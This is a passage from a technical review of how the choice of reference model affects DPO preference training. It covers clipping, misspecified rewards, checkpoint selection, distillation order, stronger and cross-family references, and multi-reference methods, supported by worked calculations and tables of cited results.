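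The paper's account of training dynamics is more convincing. Yang and colleagues define an undesirable region in which the model still misranks a pair, but by less than the reference did. Any run that starts from the reference and corrects a misranked pair in small steps has to cross this region, so being there isn't a fault in itself. But a pair can get stuck there because its gradient weight keeps shrinking as it crosses.

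One experiment used deliberately damaged references. Llama 3 8B Instruct was fine-tuned on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data and then trained with DPO on the rest. The damaged models misranked 53.2, 56.9 and 60.1 percent of the original pairs, and their length-controlled win rates after DPO were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 percent. The low scores alone don't show that the reference caused them, because the damaged model was also the initial model, and using more of the data to damage it left fewer pairs for DPO.

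Yang and colleagues' comparison of DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimization, is more informative. Their method (also abbreviated CPO, like the contrastive method mentioned earlier) adds a term to the RLHF objective that favors the chosen response in each pair. The loss they derive from this objective requires an extra margin beyond the reference's. Starting from the same damaged models, the method reached 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 percent, between 8 and 12 points more than DPO. Only the loss differed, so it must matter a good deal when the reference is bad. In the runs with the older judge and an undamaged reference, the advantage was only 1.5 points.

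The derivation may not explain this success. The extra margin is a constant times the sum of 1/π_ref for the two responses. For a response with a total log-probability of −100, 1/π_ref is about 10^43, and no model could satisfy a margin that large. A usable version has to rescale the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens, and then the formal guarantee for the original loss no longer applies directly.

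### Rewards that the model cannot express

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, instead look for the error in an assumption behind the exact RLHF solution, that the model can assign any probabilities to the possible responses. Real models have a limited number of parameters, which restricts the implicit rewards they can express.

Among the rewards the model can express, DPO provably finds the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If the model can express the true reward, DPO finds it and matches RLHF, even when the reference model prefers the rejected response. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs are common in the dataset, and DPO can make the model worse.

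In one example, a model with a single parameter θ gives three responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so all three responses are equally probable and it misranks no pair. The labels follow the true preferences exactly, but nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. To make the first more probable than the third, DPO has to raise θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three.

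If beta is 10 and we ignore the few other comparisons, DPO settles at θ = 0.1. The probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.97. RLHF with the true rewards would evaluate all the responses the model can produce, including the best one. It would move θ in the opposite direction, to about −0.05, and raise the expected reward to about 2.02. DPO reverses the order of the two best responses even though the labels are correct and the reference is neutral. Clipping wouldn't help, because no reference margin is negative.

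It is hard to judge from the example how much this matters for language models, because a model with billions of parameters can fit 60,000 preference pairs far more flexibly than a model with one parameter can fit three. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy on the training pairs eventually rose, but only after overfitting had begun, which suggests that those models could express the preferences but hadn't learned them in a way that generalized. The restriction may matter more for responses outside the data, whose probabilities change as a side effect. To reduce the problem, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the implicit rewards can take values the model alone couldn't express. They report that it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

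### When the reference is right and the label is wrong

All these remedies assume that the label is correct and the reference model is wrong. But preference labels are often wrong, which Yuan and colleagues name as a limitation of clipping. If the label is wrong and the reference model prefers the better response, DPO reduces the pair's weight early, which limits the damage, while HyPO keeps training on the pair until the model has learned the wrong preference.

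How well this defense works depends on how good the reference is. Suppose 10 percent of the labels are wrong and the reference gives the truly better response the higher probability in 55 percent of pairs, independently of the label errors. It then disagrees with the label in 46 percent of pairs, close to the share Yuan and colleagues measured under their best reference. Only 12 percent of those disagreements come from a wrong label, barely more than the 10 percent in the whole dataset, so giving these pairs less weight mostly reduces the influence of correct labels.

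If the reference were right in 90 percent of pairs, it would disagree with the label in 18 percent of them, and half of those labels would be wrong. Clipping would then strengthen as many errors as correct preferences. It is therefore safest with a weak reference and clean labels, although the best results in the ablation came from combining it with a stronger reference.

Close preferences also call for caution. When 60 percent of annotators prefer one response and 40 percent the other, a single recorded label omits the disagreement, and a loss that requires a positive policy margin treats the narrow majority's preference as a fact. The reference model keeps the policy from changing much on such weak evidence, as the KL penalty was meant to do.

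Developers can check whether these pairs are mislabeled before training, since computing the reference margins takes only one pass over the data. They can sample the pairs with the most negative margins and have people relabel them without seeing the original labels. Selecting pairs by average log-probability per token, rather than by the total, keeps the sample from consisting mostly of long chosen responses. If the new labels usually match the old ones, a lower beta or clipping is worth trying. If they often differ, correcting or removing those pairs should come first.

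## Which supervised checkpoint, and the cost of a distilled one

Besides clipping and relabeling, which keep the same reference, developers can choose a different one with almost no extra work, because a supervised run usually saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised model as the reference whenever one is available, but developers still have to choose a checkpoint. A common choice is the one with the lowest validation loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token of example responses kept out of training.

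*Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this choice often fails and that the checkpoint substantially affects the final model's quality. It attributes the failure to a conflict between the goals of supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate, and preference training, which needs a model that separates better responses from worse ones.

Suppose an early checkpoint gives the chosen response of a pair a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −210, and a later checkpoint gives them −180 and −175. If the chosen response resembles the supervised examples, the later checkpoint will tend to have the lower validation loss. But the chosen response's margin over the rejected one has fallen from +10 to −5, so the later checkpoint misranks the pair. The supervised loss doesn't reflect this change because it is computed without the rejected responses.

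### RewardRank and its reported gain

Li and colleagues propose RewardRank, a measure for choosing among checkpoints. They describe it in their abstract as a training-free estimate of the initial implicit alignment between the reference model and the preference objective, but give no formula there. A developer can apparently score every saved checkpoint before DPO begins and then train only from the best one.

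The measure probably uses either the checkpoint's plain probabilities, for instance the share of preference pairs it ranks correctly, or its probabilities relative to another model, such as the base model. It can't be the ordinary implicit reward with each checkpoint as its own reference, because that is zero for every response. Ranking accuracy would be a weak signal if, as Chen and colleagues found, supervised training barely changes it. An accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 1.6 points with 1,000 pairs and 0.5 points with about 10,000.

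On the Zephyr recipe, Li and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 67.6 percent in length-controlled win rate, which would raise a win rate of 10 percent to 16.8 percent. In the abstract, they compare their selected model with "baselines" but don't specify which one gave the largest gain. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is the obvious candidate. Since 67.6 percent is the maximum, the typical gain is probably smaller.

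The selected checkpoint was both the initial model and the reference, so the gain can't be credited to the reference alone. The starting weights affect training from the first step, but the reference matters only once the model has moved away from it.

Separating the effect of the starting checkpoint from the effect of the reference would take four runs with two checkpoints, A and B. Two runs would train each checkpoint with itself as the reference, and two would train each with the other as the reference. Both checkpoints are already on disk, so the crossed runs would take little more compute than the usual ones.

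### Validation loss as a guide

Work on supervised training alone also suggests that validation loss is a poor guide to choosing a checkpoint. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studies agents fine-tuned on demonstrations from a teacher model. In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded validation curve, the loss was lowest after the first epoch. The checkpoint that solved the most development questions always came from the third epoch or later.

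Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, analyzed 75 supervised runs, most of them in mathematics. On average, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32).

The loss can rise without the answers getting worse because very improbable tokens weigh heavily in the average. Suppose training raises the probability of nine in ten tokens in the validation responses from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers that of the remaining tenth from 0.1 to 0.02. The loss rises from 0.43 to 0.49. Yet if the model always outputs its most likely token, it now makes the same choices with more confidence, since it was already unlikely to pick the tokens that lost probability.

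Chang and colleagues also tried a more direct rule, keeping the checkpoint that answered the validation problems most accurately. In the 60 mathematics runs with complete records, which used about 300 validation examples, this beat the lowest-loss rule by 0.71 points. Its advantage over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. So a selection method can clearly beat the lowest-loss rule without improving on the last checkpoint. If the 67.6 percent gain is relative to the lowest-loss checkpoint, the same could be true of RewardRank.

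Selecting a checkpoint on the test questions makes the benefit look larger than it is. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

### DPO from earlier and later checkpoints

None of those runs went on to preference training. The few studies that included it disagree about how much supervised training is best. *From SFT to RL* (2026) tested this on vulnerability detection, which means finding security flaws in code. DPO from a checkpoint with five epochs of supervised training scored 34.9 percent higher, in relative terms, than DPO from a checkpoint with one epoch. The supervised model also improved over those epochs.

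In the same test, ORPO, a preference method without a reference model, gained 14.5 percent. That gain can only come from the better starting point. Part of DPO's larger gain might come from the better reference, but the two methods differ in other ways, and DPO had more room to improve because it was behind ORPO at one epoch.

On paraphrase detection, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, the choice of checkpoint hardly mattered. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports 89.77 percent accuracy when DPO started from the third-epoch checkpoint and 90.05 percent when it started from the ninth. Supervised training alone reached 89.87 percent. Preference pairs add little in this kind of task because the rejected response is just the wrong label.

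Other results favor a lighter supervised stage. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) lowered the learning rate of supervised training and left the preference-training settings unchanged. The final models improved with both DPO and SimPO. Since SimPO uses no reference model, here too the starting point matters apart from its role as the reference.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar conflict in supervised training before reinforcement learning. Training for more epochs kept raising the supervised model's score, even when it was heavily overtrained, but reduced how much reinforcement learning could then improve it. The model with the best supervised score was typically not the best after reinforcement learning. It isn't clear whether DPO has the same problem, because reinforcement learning depends on the model producing varied attempts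 and DPO with a fixed dataset doesn't.

The best number of epochs seems to depend on how much the model still has to learn from the examples. A developer can keep the last checkpoint as the default and try short DPO runs from one or two earlier ones. The prompts used to choose a checkpoint should differ from those used in the final evaluation. With AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions, a win rate near 20 percent has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, so small differences between neighboring checkpoints are mostly noise.

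### Distillation before preference training

Small models often come from distillation, in which a student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, Cha and Cho found that a more selective teacher leads the student to concentrate on the likeliest outputs and cover less of the rest. The student's samples are better on average (higher precision) but less varied (lower recall).

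A distilled model could be a poor reference. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, first released in September 2025, Cha and Cho argue that behavior removed by distillation is hard to restore through preference training. They recommend training the larger model on preferences before distilling it. This section calls that order align-first and the usual order distill-first.

Their controlled experiment used points in a plane instead of text. The true distribution had eight equally common Gaussian clusters, arranged in a three-by-three grid without its center. The high-recall reference was a mixture of six Gaussians fitted to samples from this distribution. The low-recall reference was a mixture of four or three Gaussians distilled from the high-recall one. The reward function gave the highest scores to points near the center of one corner cluster, the target. Each setting had 20 independent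 runs.

Before any preference training, the six-Gaussian reference model already produced more than twice as many points in the region of highest reward as the three-Gaussian one. Both orders ended with a compact model, so the final models compared had the same number of Gaussians.

With DPO, align-first gave a higher average reward and higher target precision. When the policy generated new pairs throughout training, this held across values of beta and numbers of iterations, and align-first also varied less between runs. When the pairs came from the initial reference and stayed fixed, align-first still had better target scores and also higher overall recall, but the two orders were about equally stable.

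PPO gave a similar ranking, except that distill-first sometimes had the higher overall recall at a beta of 1 or more. But its target precision collapsed in those runs, so the model was spreading probability widely without recovering the target. Longer training didn't fix distill-first, whose rewards leveled off early.

### The experiment with SmolLM2

Cha and Cho repeated the comparison with SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. The 1.7B model stood in for the true distribution. A 360M model trained on its samples was the high-recall reference, and a 135M model distilled from the 360M one was the low-recall reference. All text began with the prompt "The".

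A second 135M model, trained on low-temperature samples from the 360M model, was the judge, and the response to which it assigned a higher probability became the chosen one. DPO used newly generated pairs and a beta of 0.7, and the results are averages over three seeds.

With DPO, align-first again had higher reward and target precision, and lower variance, but distill-first had slightly higher overall recall. Cha and Cho attribute the recall difference to align-first's final distillation, which gives up some coverage for precision. With PPO, align-first was ahead on all three measures. Even its intermediate 360M model beat the final distill-first model on reward and precision, so the final distillation can't explain all of align-first's advantage with PPO.

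These experiments provide little evidence about rare behavior, because the target cluster in the plane holds one eighth of the true data, and the low temperature in the SmolLM2 experiment makes the judge favor text that is already likely under the 360M model. The abstract of the paper's ICML 2026 version no longer mentions rare behaviors and refers instead to target capabilities that distillation pruned.

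The description still fits the SmolLM2 experiment poorly. The distilled model learned from samples drawn at a temperature of 0.95, which makes likely tokens slightly likelier. A token that was 100 times as probable as another becomes 127 times as probable. This shifts the distilled model in the same direction as the judge does, so it is hard to see how the temperature could have removed what the judge prefers.

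### Whether DPO's gradient vanishes

Cha and Cho also give a reason specific to DPO. They argue that if the reference gives a desirable response almost no probability, the log ratio between the trained model and the reference becomes large and discourages the updates that would bring the response back. The gradient weight in the loss would then vanish.

This can't be true at the start, when the distilled model is its own reference and every pair has a weight of one half. If training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor F, the relative margin is log F and the weight is

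$$\sigma(-\beta\log F)=\frac{1}{1+F^{\beta}}$$

The starting probability doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because a rarer response needs a larger F to become common. The table gives the weight when the chosen response reaches a probability of 0.1, assuming the rejected response's probability doesn't change.

| Starting probability | F | Weight at beta 0.1 | Weight at beta 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
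| 0.01 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.008 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.0003 |

At the beta of 0.7 used in the SmolLM2 experiment, the gradient fades long before a very rare response becomes common. Yuan and colleagues described the same early fading for misranked pairs. At the usual beta of 0.1, the gradient stays strong enough to keep raising the response's probability. So the argument holds for the later part of training with a high beta, but not for low-recall references in general.

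### How much comes from size and sampling

A response can also fail to come back because it never appears in the training pairs. In the SmolLM2 experiment, the policy generated 256,000 responses, 128 in each of 2,000 iterations. A response whose probability stays at one in a million has about a 23 percent chance of appearing at least once in that sample. If it never appears, there is no pair from which to learn it, whichever reference is used. Cha and Cho recognize this "sampling trap" as a distinct problem, but their design doesn't separate its effect from that of the reference. Even their fixed DPO pairs came from the initial reference model.

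We can do a rough calculation for PPO using the Gaussian experiment. If the grid is centered on zero, the clusters nearest to the target are 1.5 away. Suppose the compact model has lost the target but kept one of those neighbors at its true width. At a beta of 0.5, the reward outweighs the reference. In the exact RLHF optimum, a point 0.4 from the target's center would have about nine times the density of the neighbor's center, so much of the probability should end up near the target.

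However, PPO has to find that region by sampling, and fewer than 4 in a million points from the neighboring cluster land within 0.5 of the target's center. The KL penalty permits the recovery in this case, and the main obstacle is the lack of samples.

This should be easier for DPO, because the labels always favor the point closer to the target, even when both are far away. Distill-first still did worse with DPO, so a lack of samples near the target may not fully explain the result.

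The two methods also apply preference training to models of different sizes, 360M in align-first and 135M in distill-first. A 135M model can evidently represent the target, since the judge is that size, but it may be harder to steer there with preference pairs. In align-first, the small model learns the target from complete texts by a teacher that already prefers it, and the paper's distillation procedure generates ten million of these texts. In distill-first, the small model has at most 128,000 preference pairs to learn from. The advantage may therefore come as much from the amount and kind of training data as from the reference.

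Two more runs would help separate these causes. The first would keep the distilled 135M model as both the initial model and the reference but take the preference pairs from the 360M model, to test the effect of sampling. The second would start from the distilled model and use those same pairs, but with the 360M model as the reference, to test the effect of the reference.

Developers who control the whole process may still find it worth trying to align the model before distilling it, because the comparison of final models doesn't depend on which cause is right. Those who have only a distilled model can add preference pairs written by a broader model and keep beta low. If the desired responses are still very improbable, light supervised training on them before DPO addresses the problem more directly than changing the reference.

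## Stronger reference models and models from other families

Any language model that can assign probabilities to the text can supply the reference margins, even one from a different family than the model being trained. Liu and colleagues tested whether a stronger model makes a better reference.

They trained the two supervised models from their beta experiments, Mistral 7B from the Zephyr recipe and Tulu 2 7B, on UltraFeedback. As the reference for each, they tried the model itself and two stronger models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which score 20.55 and 34.40 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the best score for each combination over five values of beta.

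| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

With Mistral Instruct as the reference, the Mistral model ended 4 points higher than with the usual reference. Tulu 2 ended slightly worse than before DPO with that same reference, but improved a little with Llama 3 as the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base model, while Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2.

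### Why the best beta rose

The full results show that the best beta changed along with the reference.

| Beta | Mistral, itself | Mistral, Mistral Instruct | Mistral, Llama 3 | Tulu, itself | Tulu, Mistral Instruct | Tulu, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 18.74 | 13.29 | | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | | 20.25 | 9.59 | | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 9.38 | degenerate | 10.31 |
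| 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 | 7.86 | degenerate | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate | degenerate | 3.29 |

(Tulu's best score with itself as the reference, 10.46, came at a beta of 0.02, which the runs with other references skipped.)

The two models did best at betas of 0.01 and 0.02 when each served as its own reference. Each did best at 1.0, 50 to 100 times higher, with the stronger reference that suited it. The gradient weight explains why such a high beta can work. If the reference is also the initial model, a beta of 1 stops training on a pair almost as soon as the pair's margin begins to move. A reference with a larger margin lets the model improve more before the weight becomes small.

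For a pair with a margin of −5 under the initial model and +15 under a stronger reference, the table shows how high the policy margin has to rise before the pair's gradient weight falls to 0.12.

| Reference | Beta 0.01 | Beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model (margin −5) | 195 | −3 |
| Stronger model (margin +15) | 215 | 17 |

At a beta of 0.01, the choice between these references hardly matters, because training pushes the margin far past both of them. At a beta of 1, training raises the policy margin to about the reference margin and then nearly stops. DPO with a stronger reference and a high beta therefore comes close to copying the reference's margins where they are higher than the policy's, but it doesn't lower the policy's margins where they are higher than the reference's. For a pair with a margin of +15 under the initial model and −5 under the reference, the weight at a beta of 1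 starts at about two in a billion, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report using their best Mistral model, already trained with DPO at a beta of 0.01, as the reference for new runs from the original supervised model. The best beta was again 1.0, with a score of 16.75. The other four values gave scores between 14.80 and 15.20. The reference itself scored 16.24, so the new model's lead of half a point is too small to mean much, but the shift to a higher best beta fits the other runs. The next section covers a method that Pan and colleagues built on a similar idea.

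### Whether similarity explains the scores

Only two of the four combinations with an outside reference differ clearly from the usual setup. On this benchmark, the standard error of a single score near 10 is about 1 point, which is larger than Tulu's gain of 0.71 points with Llama 3. Mistral's best score with Llama 3 is 0.88 points below its score with itself as the reference, and this difference is also within the noise. The interpretation therefore depends on one success, Mistral with Mistral Instruct, and one failure, Tulu with the same reference.

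Family names are also a weak guide to similarity. Llama 2 and Llama 3 have the same developer and related architectures, but Meta trained Llama 3 on a new and much larger corpus and gave it a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, while Llama 3 has about 128,000. Mistral Instruct failed as a reference for Tulu 2 7B even though it is closer to that model in vocabulary and number of parameters than a 70B Llama 3 is.

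The scores also vary irregularly with beta. Mistral's score with Llama 3 as the reference fell from 13.29 to 9.59 as beta dropped from 10 to 1, then rose to 15.37 at 0.01. Checkpoint selection may have added to the irregularity. Liu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. That loss depends on beta and the reference margins, so changing either can change which checkpoint is kept.

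Tulu's failure is also odd. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, Tulu degenerated at a beta of 0.1, which was safe when Tulu was its own reference, but stayed close to its original score at betas of 1 and 10. A poor match between the models could cause this, but so could a mistake in formatting the text for the reference model. Comparing the margins of individual pairs under both models would help distinguish the two explanations.

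Neither model overtook the stronger reference it was trained against. Mistral reached 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55, and Tulu stayed 23 points below Llama 3. Mistral's result is what one would expect if the run mostly transferred the reference's judgments. But a developer who has Mistral Instruct could start DPO from that model instead. The experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show that the stronger model is more useful as a reference than as a starting point. A stronger model might still be worth using as a reference if it is too large to deploy, as Llama 3 70B could be.

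### Using a reference with another tokenizer

Tulu 2 and Llama 3 split the same response into different tokens, so their probabilities for individual tokens don't correspond. But the DPO loss uses only each model's total log-probability for the response, which is the same text for both models.

Suppose a response contains the word "tokenizer". One model splits it into "token" and "izer", with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.60, which gives the word a probability of 0.060. Another splits it into "tok", "en" and "izer", with probabilities of 0.12, 0.80 and 0.50, for a total of 0.048. The two totals are comparable even though the first model has no probability for "tok" as a separate step. (A model could also produce the word from a less usual sequence of tokens. The total for the standard split therefore slightly understates the probability of the text, but the difference is usually small.)

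In practice, a developer converts each prompt and response back to plain text, runs it through the reference's own tokenizer, and stores one total per response before training. Several details can make the stored numbers wrong:

- **The chat template.** The text needs the reference's own template. With the wrong one, the reference computes the probability of the response in a context it rarely saw in training. Part of the error affects both responses equally and cancels in the margin, but not necessarily all of it.
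- **The end of the answer.** Models mark the end of a turn with different special tokens, so the developer has to replace one model's marker with the other's. Suppose a model gives the marker a probability of 0.9 after a complete response and 0.001 after one that breaks off in the middle of a sentence. That token alone contributes 6.8 to the margin. If the trained model's total includes it and the reference's doesn't, the relative margin is off by that amount. At a beta of 0.1 this changes the initial weight from 0.50 to 0.34, and at a beta of 1 it nearly removes the pair.
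- **Averages per token.** Some variants of DPO divide each log-probability by the number of tokens. A response with a total of −180 averages −0.60 over 300 tokens but −0.75 over 240. Dividing by the number of characters avoids the mismatch.

The end-of-text token needs special care because DPO changes its probability so much. Liu and colleagues found that, in the runs where the supervised Mistral was its own reference, the token's probability fell by a factor of more than 10,000 on average, the largest drop of any common token. Lower betas made the drop larger and the answers longer.

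### Credit for individual tokens

A different tokenizer rules out scoring individual tokens, a common use of the implicit reward. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) splits the reward into a contribution from each token, equal to beta times the log of the ratio of the token's probability after DPO to its probability under the reference. This shows which tokens made a response better or worse, but only if both models assign a probability to the same token at the same position.

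*CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of credit to models with different tokenizers. It splits the text wherever both tokenizers have a token boundary. In the earlier example, this gives the spans "token" and "izer". The second model's probability for "token" is 0.12 times 0.80, or 0.096, which can be compared with the first model's 0.10.

The log ratio between two models with different tokenizers can be computed for whole responses but not for individual tokens, though the paper states that the mismatch makes it impossible to compute. The spans cover the entire text, so with equal weights their log-probabilities add up to the total that ordinary DPO uses. Alignment is necessary because CTPD weights the spans differently. It computes the weights with two extra versions of the stronger model, one trained with DPO on the preference pairs and the other on the same pairs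 reversed. A span in a chosen response gets more weight if the first version assigns it a higher probability than the second does.

In the larger experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback with Qwen 2.5 14B as the reference model. Both models had already been through supervised training. The scores are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics.

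| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 64.54 |
| DPO | 65.64 |
| CTPD with the Llama model as reference | 65.27 |
| CTPD with the Qwen model as reference | 67.42 |

Replacing the Llama reference with Qwen raised the average by 2.15 points. The largest gain was on GSM8K, from 52.69 to 57.47. Without the Qwen reference, the method did slightly worse than plain DPO, so the span weights alone didn't produce the improvement.

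This is the best evidence that a useful reference can come from another family, but the comparison is a single run of each version, and the paper gives one beta, 0.1, for the method. The best beta for a model's own reference was much lower in the experiments with Mistral and Tulu, so tuning might narrow the gap. The benchmarks also test knowledge and reasoning more than the quality of conversation, which AlpacaEval 2 measures.

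*CAST* (2026) distills a teacher into a student that generates its own responses. It gives credit from the teacher only to tokens that align, and a penalty keeps the student's other predictions close to their initial probabilities.

### Several references at once

If different models are good at different things, a developer might want to use more than one as a reference. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, start from the RLHF objective and replace its single KL penalty with a weighted sum:

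$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here π_1 to π_K are the references, and their weights α_k add up to 1. The paper considers an exact solution difficult and optimizes a lower bound instead. But an exact solution exists, which Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, credit to Aminian and colleagues. Because the weights add up to 1, the penalty terms combine into the average of log π − Σ α_k log π_k. This is the ordinary penalty with a single reference proportional to the product of the π_k, each raised to the power α_k. In the DPO loss, the constant that normalizes this product cancels, and the reference margin becomes

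$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\Delta_k$$

So with fixed weights, exact multi-reference DPO is ordinary DPO with the average of the references' margins.

The lower bound in Le and colleagues' method, MRPO, leads to a weighted harmonic mean of the probabilities instead:

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The smallest probability dominates a harmonic mean. References' log-probabilities for a whole response can easily differ by tens, so the mean depends almost entirely on the smallest probability. The table illustrates this with two equally weighted references, A and B.

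| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under A | −200 | −210 | +10 |
| Log-probability under B | −260 | −255 | −5 |
| Exact solution, before normalizing | −230 | −232.5 | +2.5 |
| Harmonic mean | −259.3 | −254.3 | −5 |
| Harmonic mean with clipping | −209.3 | −219.9 | +10.6 |

The harmonic mean reproduces B's margin rather than A's only because B gives both responses lower probabilities. In ordinary DPO, lowering both probabilities by the same factor would not change the margin.

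Le and colleagues found that training was unstable when the reference models came from different families, whose log-probabilities for the same input can differ by hundreds. The loss sometimes reached 10 or even infinity. To prevent this, they clip the log-probabilities of every additional reference to a range around those of the initial model. Their preferred range is about 5 percent on either side.

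If A is the initial model, clipping raises B's log-probabilities to about −210 and −221. The final margin of +10.6 is A's margin increased by a few percent, and it no longer reflects B's disagreement. If B instead gave both responses much higher probabilities than A, the harmonic mean would depend almost entirely on A, and the method would reduce to ordinary DPO. An additional reference can therefore matter only in limited cases, such as when its total log-probabilities are already close to the initial model's.

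The weights in MRPO come from the size of each reference's margin:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{|\Delta_k|}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}|\Delta_i|}$$

Because of the absolute value, a reference that strongly favors the rejected response gets as much weight as one that strongly favors the chosen response. In practice, the weights have little effect inside the harmonic mean, because multiplying a weight by ten changes its term by only 2.3 on the log scale. This fits the finding that the adaptive weights performed about as well as the best fixed ones.

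### What the MRPO experiments found

On UltraFeedback, adding Mistral as a second reference raised the preference accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 69.8 percent with DPO to 72.9 percent with MRPO. When Mistral was trained with Llama as the second reference, its accuracy rose from 72.0 to 73.2 percent. MRPO also outperformed DPO on five other preference datasets.

These accuracies aren't directly comparable because Le and colleagues scored each model by its implicit reward relative to its own reference. If the policy margin on a pair is +5, the pair counts as wrong when the reference margin is +10 but correct when it is −5. A reference that ranks responses badly can therefore raise the reported accuracy without any change in the trained model.

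The benchmark results avoid this problem. They cover six tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics after training on UltraFeedback.

| Model in training | DPO | MRPO, two references | MRPO, three references |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 65.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat | 54.0 | | 55.3 |

The gains of 1.0 to 1.3 points with three references are consistent, but they come mostly from a few tests. For Mistral, GSM8K rose by 6.8 points, which accounts for the whole increase in the average. For Llama, most of the gain came from TruthfulQA. Training TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, with Mistral as the second reference raised its average by only 0.2 points over DPO.

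One experiment trained a Llama model on 2,178 pairs on mathematics and compared a second reference from the same family with one from another family. With the best clipping range, adding a Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca raised accuracy from 54 to 56 percent, while adding Mistral raised it to 61 percent. Le and colleagues conclude that diverse references are more useful as long as clipping keeps training stable. This contradicts the similarity explanation for Mistral and Tulu, but the evidence is weak, since accuracy again depends on each method's own reference and the test set had only 242 pairs. None of the experiments used the other model as the only reference.

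### Seven references, alone and combined

Wu and Echarghaoui trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct with each of seven reference models: the model itself, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Yi 1.5 9B and Phi-3 Medium (14B). Each run used 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF, and they averaged the results over three random samples of UltraFeedback and five of SafeRLHF. They measured accuracy by the trained model's average log-probability per token, so the reference does not directly affect the score.

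They argued that MRPO's weights are unsound because they come from the same pairs the model is training on. Their alternatives set the weights from separate validation data or from earlier training batches. One weights each reference in proportion to its ranking accuracy on validation pairs. Another picks one reference for each batch and gradually favors those that seem to improve validation accuracy. They also tested a simpler method that sums a separate DPO loss for each reference.

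On SafeRLHF, all their weighting rules beat the original MRPO. But for six of the seven models, a single reference did better than every combination. On UltraFeedback, only one combination, the sum of separate losses weighted by validation accuracy, had a higher average than the single references, and that advantage is uncertain given the error bars. The simple sum of losses generally did at least as well as the harmonic mean, contrary to what Le and colleagues had found.

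Phi-3 was the weak reference when used alone. Its margins were large but often had the wrong sign. The rules based on margin size ignore the sign, so they gave Phi-3 most of the weight. Phi-3 was also in the pool for every combination, which complicates the main comparison. Repeating the experiment without it would show whether combining references is itself harmful or whether Phi-3 caused the poor results.

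Several combinations, including the original MRPO, failed on UltraFeedback with invalid gradients. The paper is inconsistent about which of the new rules also failed. Wu and Echarghaoui attribute the failures to the harmonic mean's sensitivity to small changes in the references' probabilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the log scale the harmonic mean never changes by more than the input that changes most, and any finite reference margin gives a gradient weight between 0 and 1. An infinite or undefined log-probability, or a fault elsewhere in the software, seems a more likely cause.

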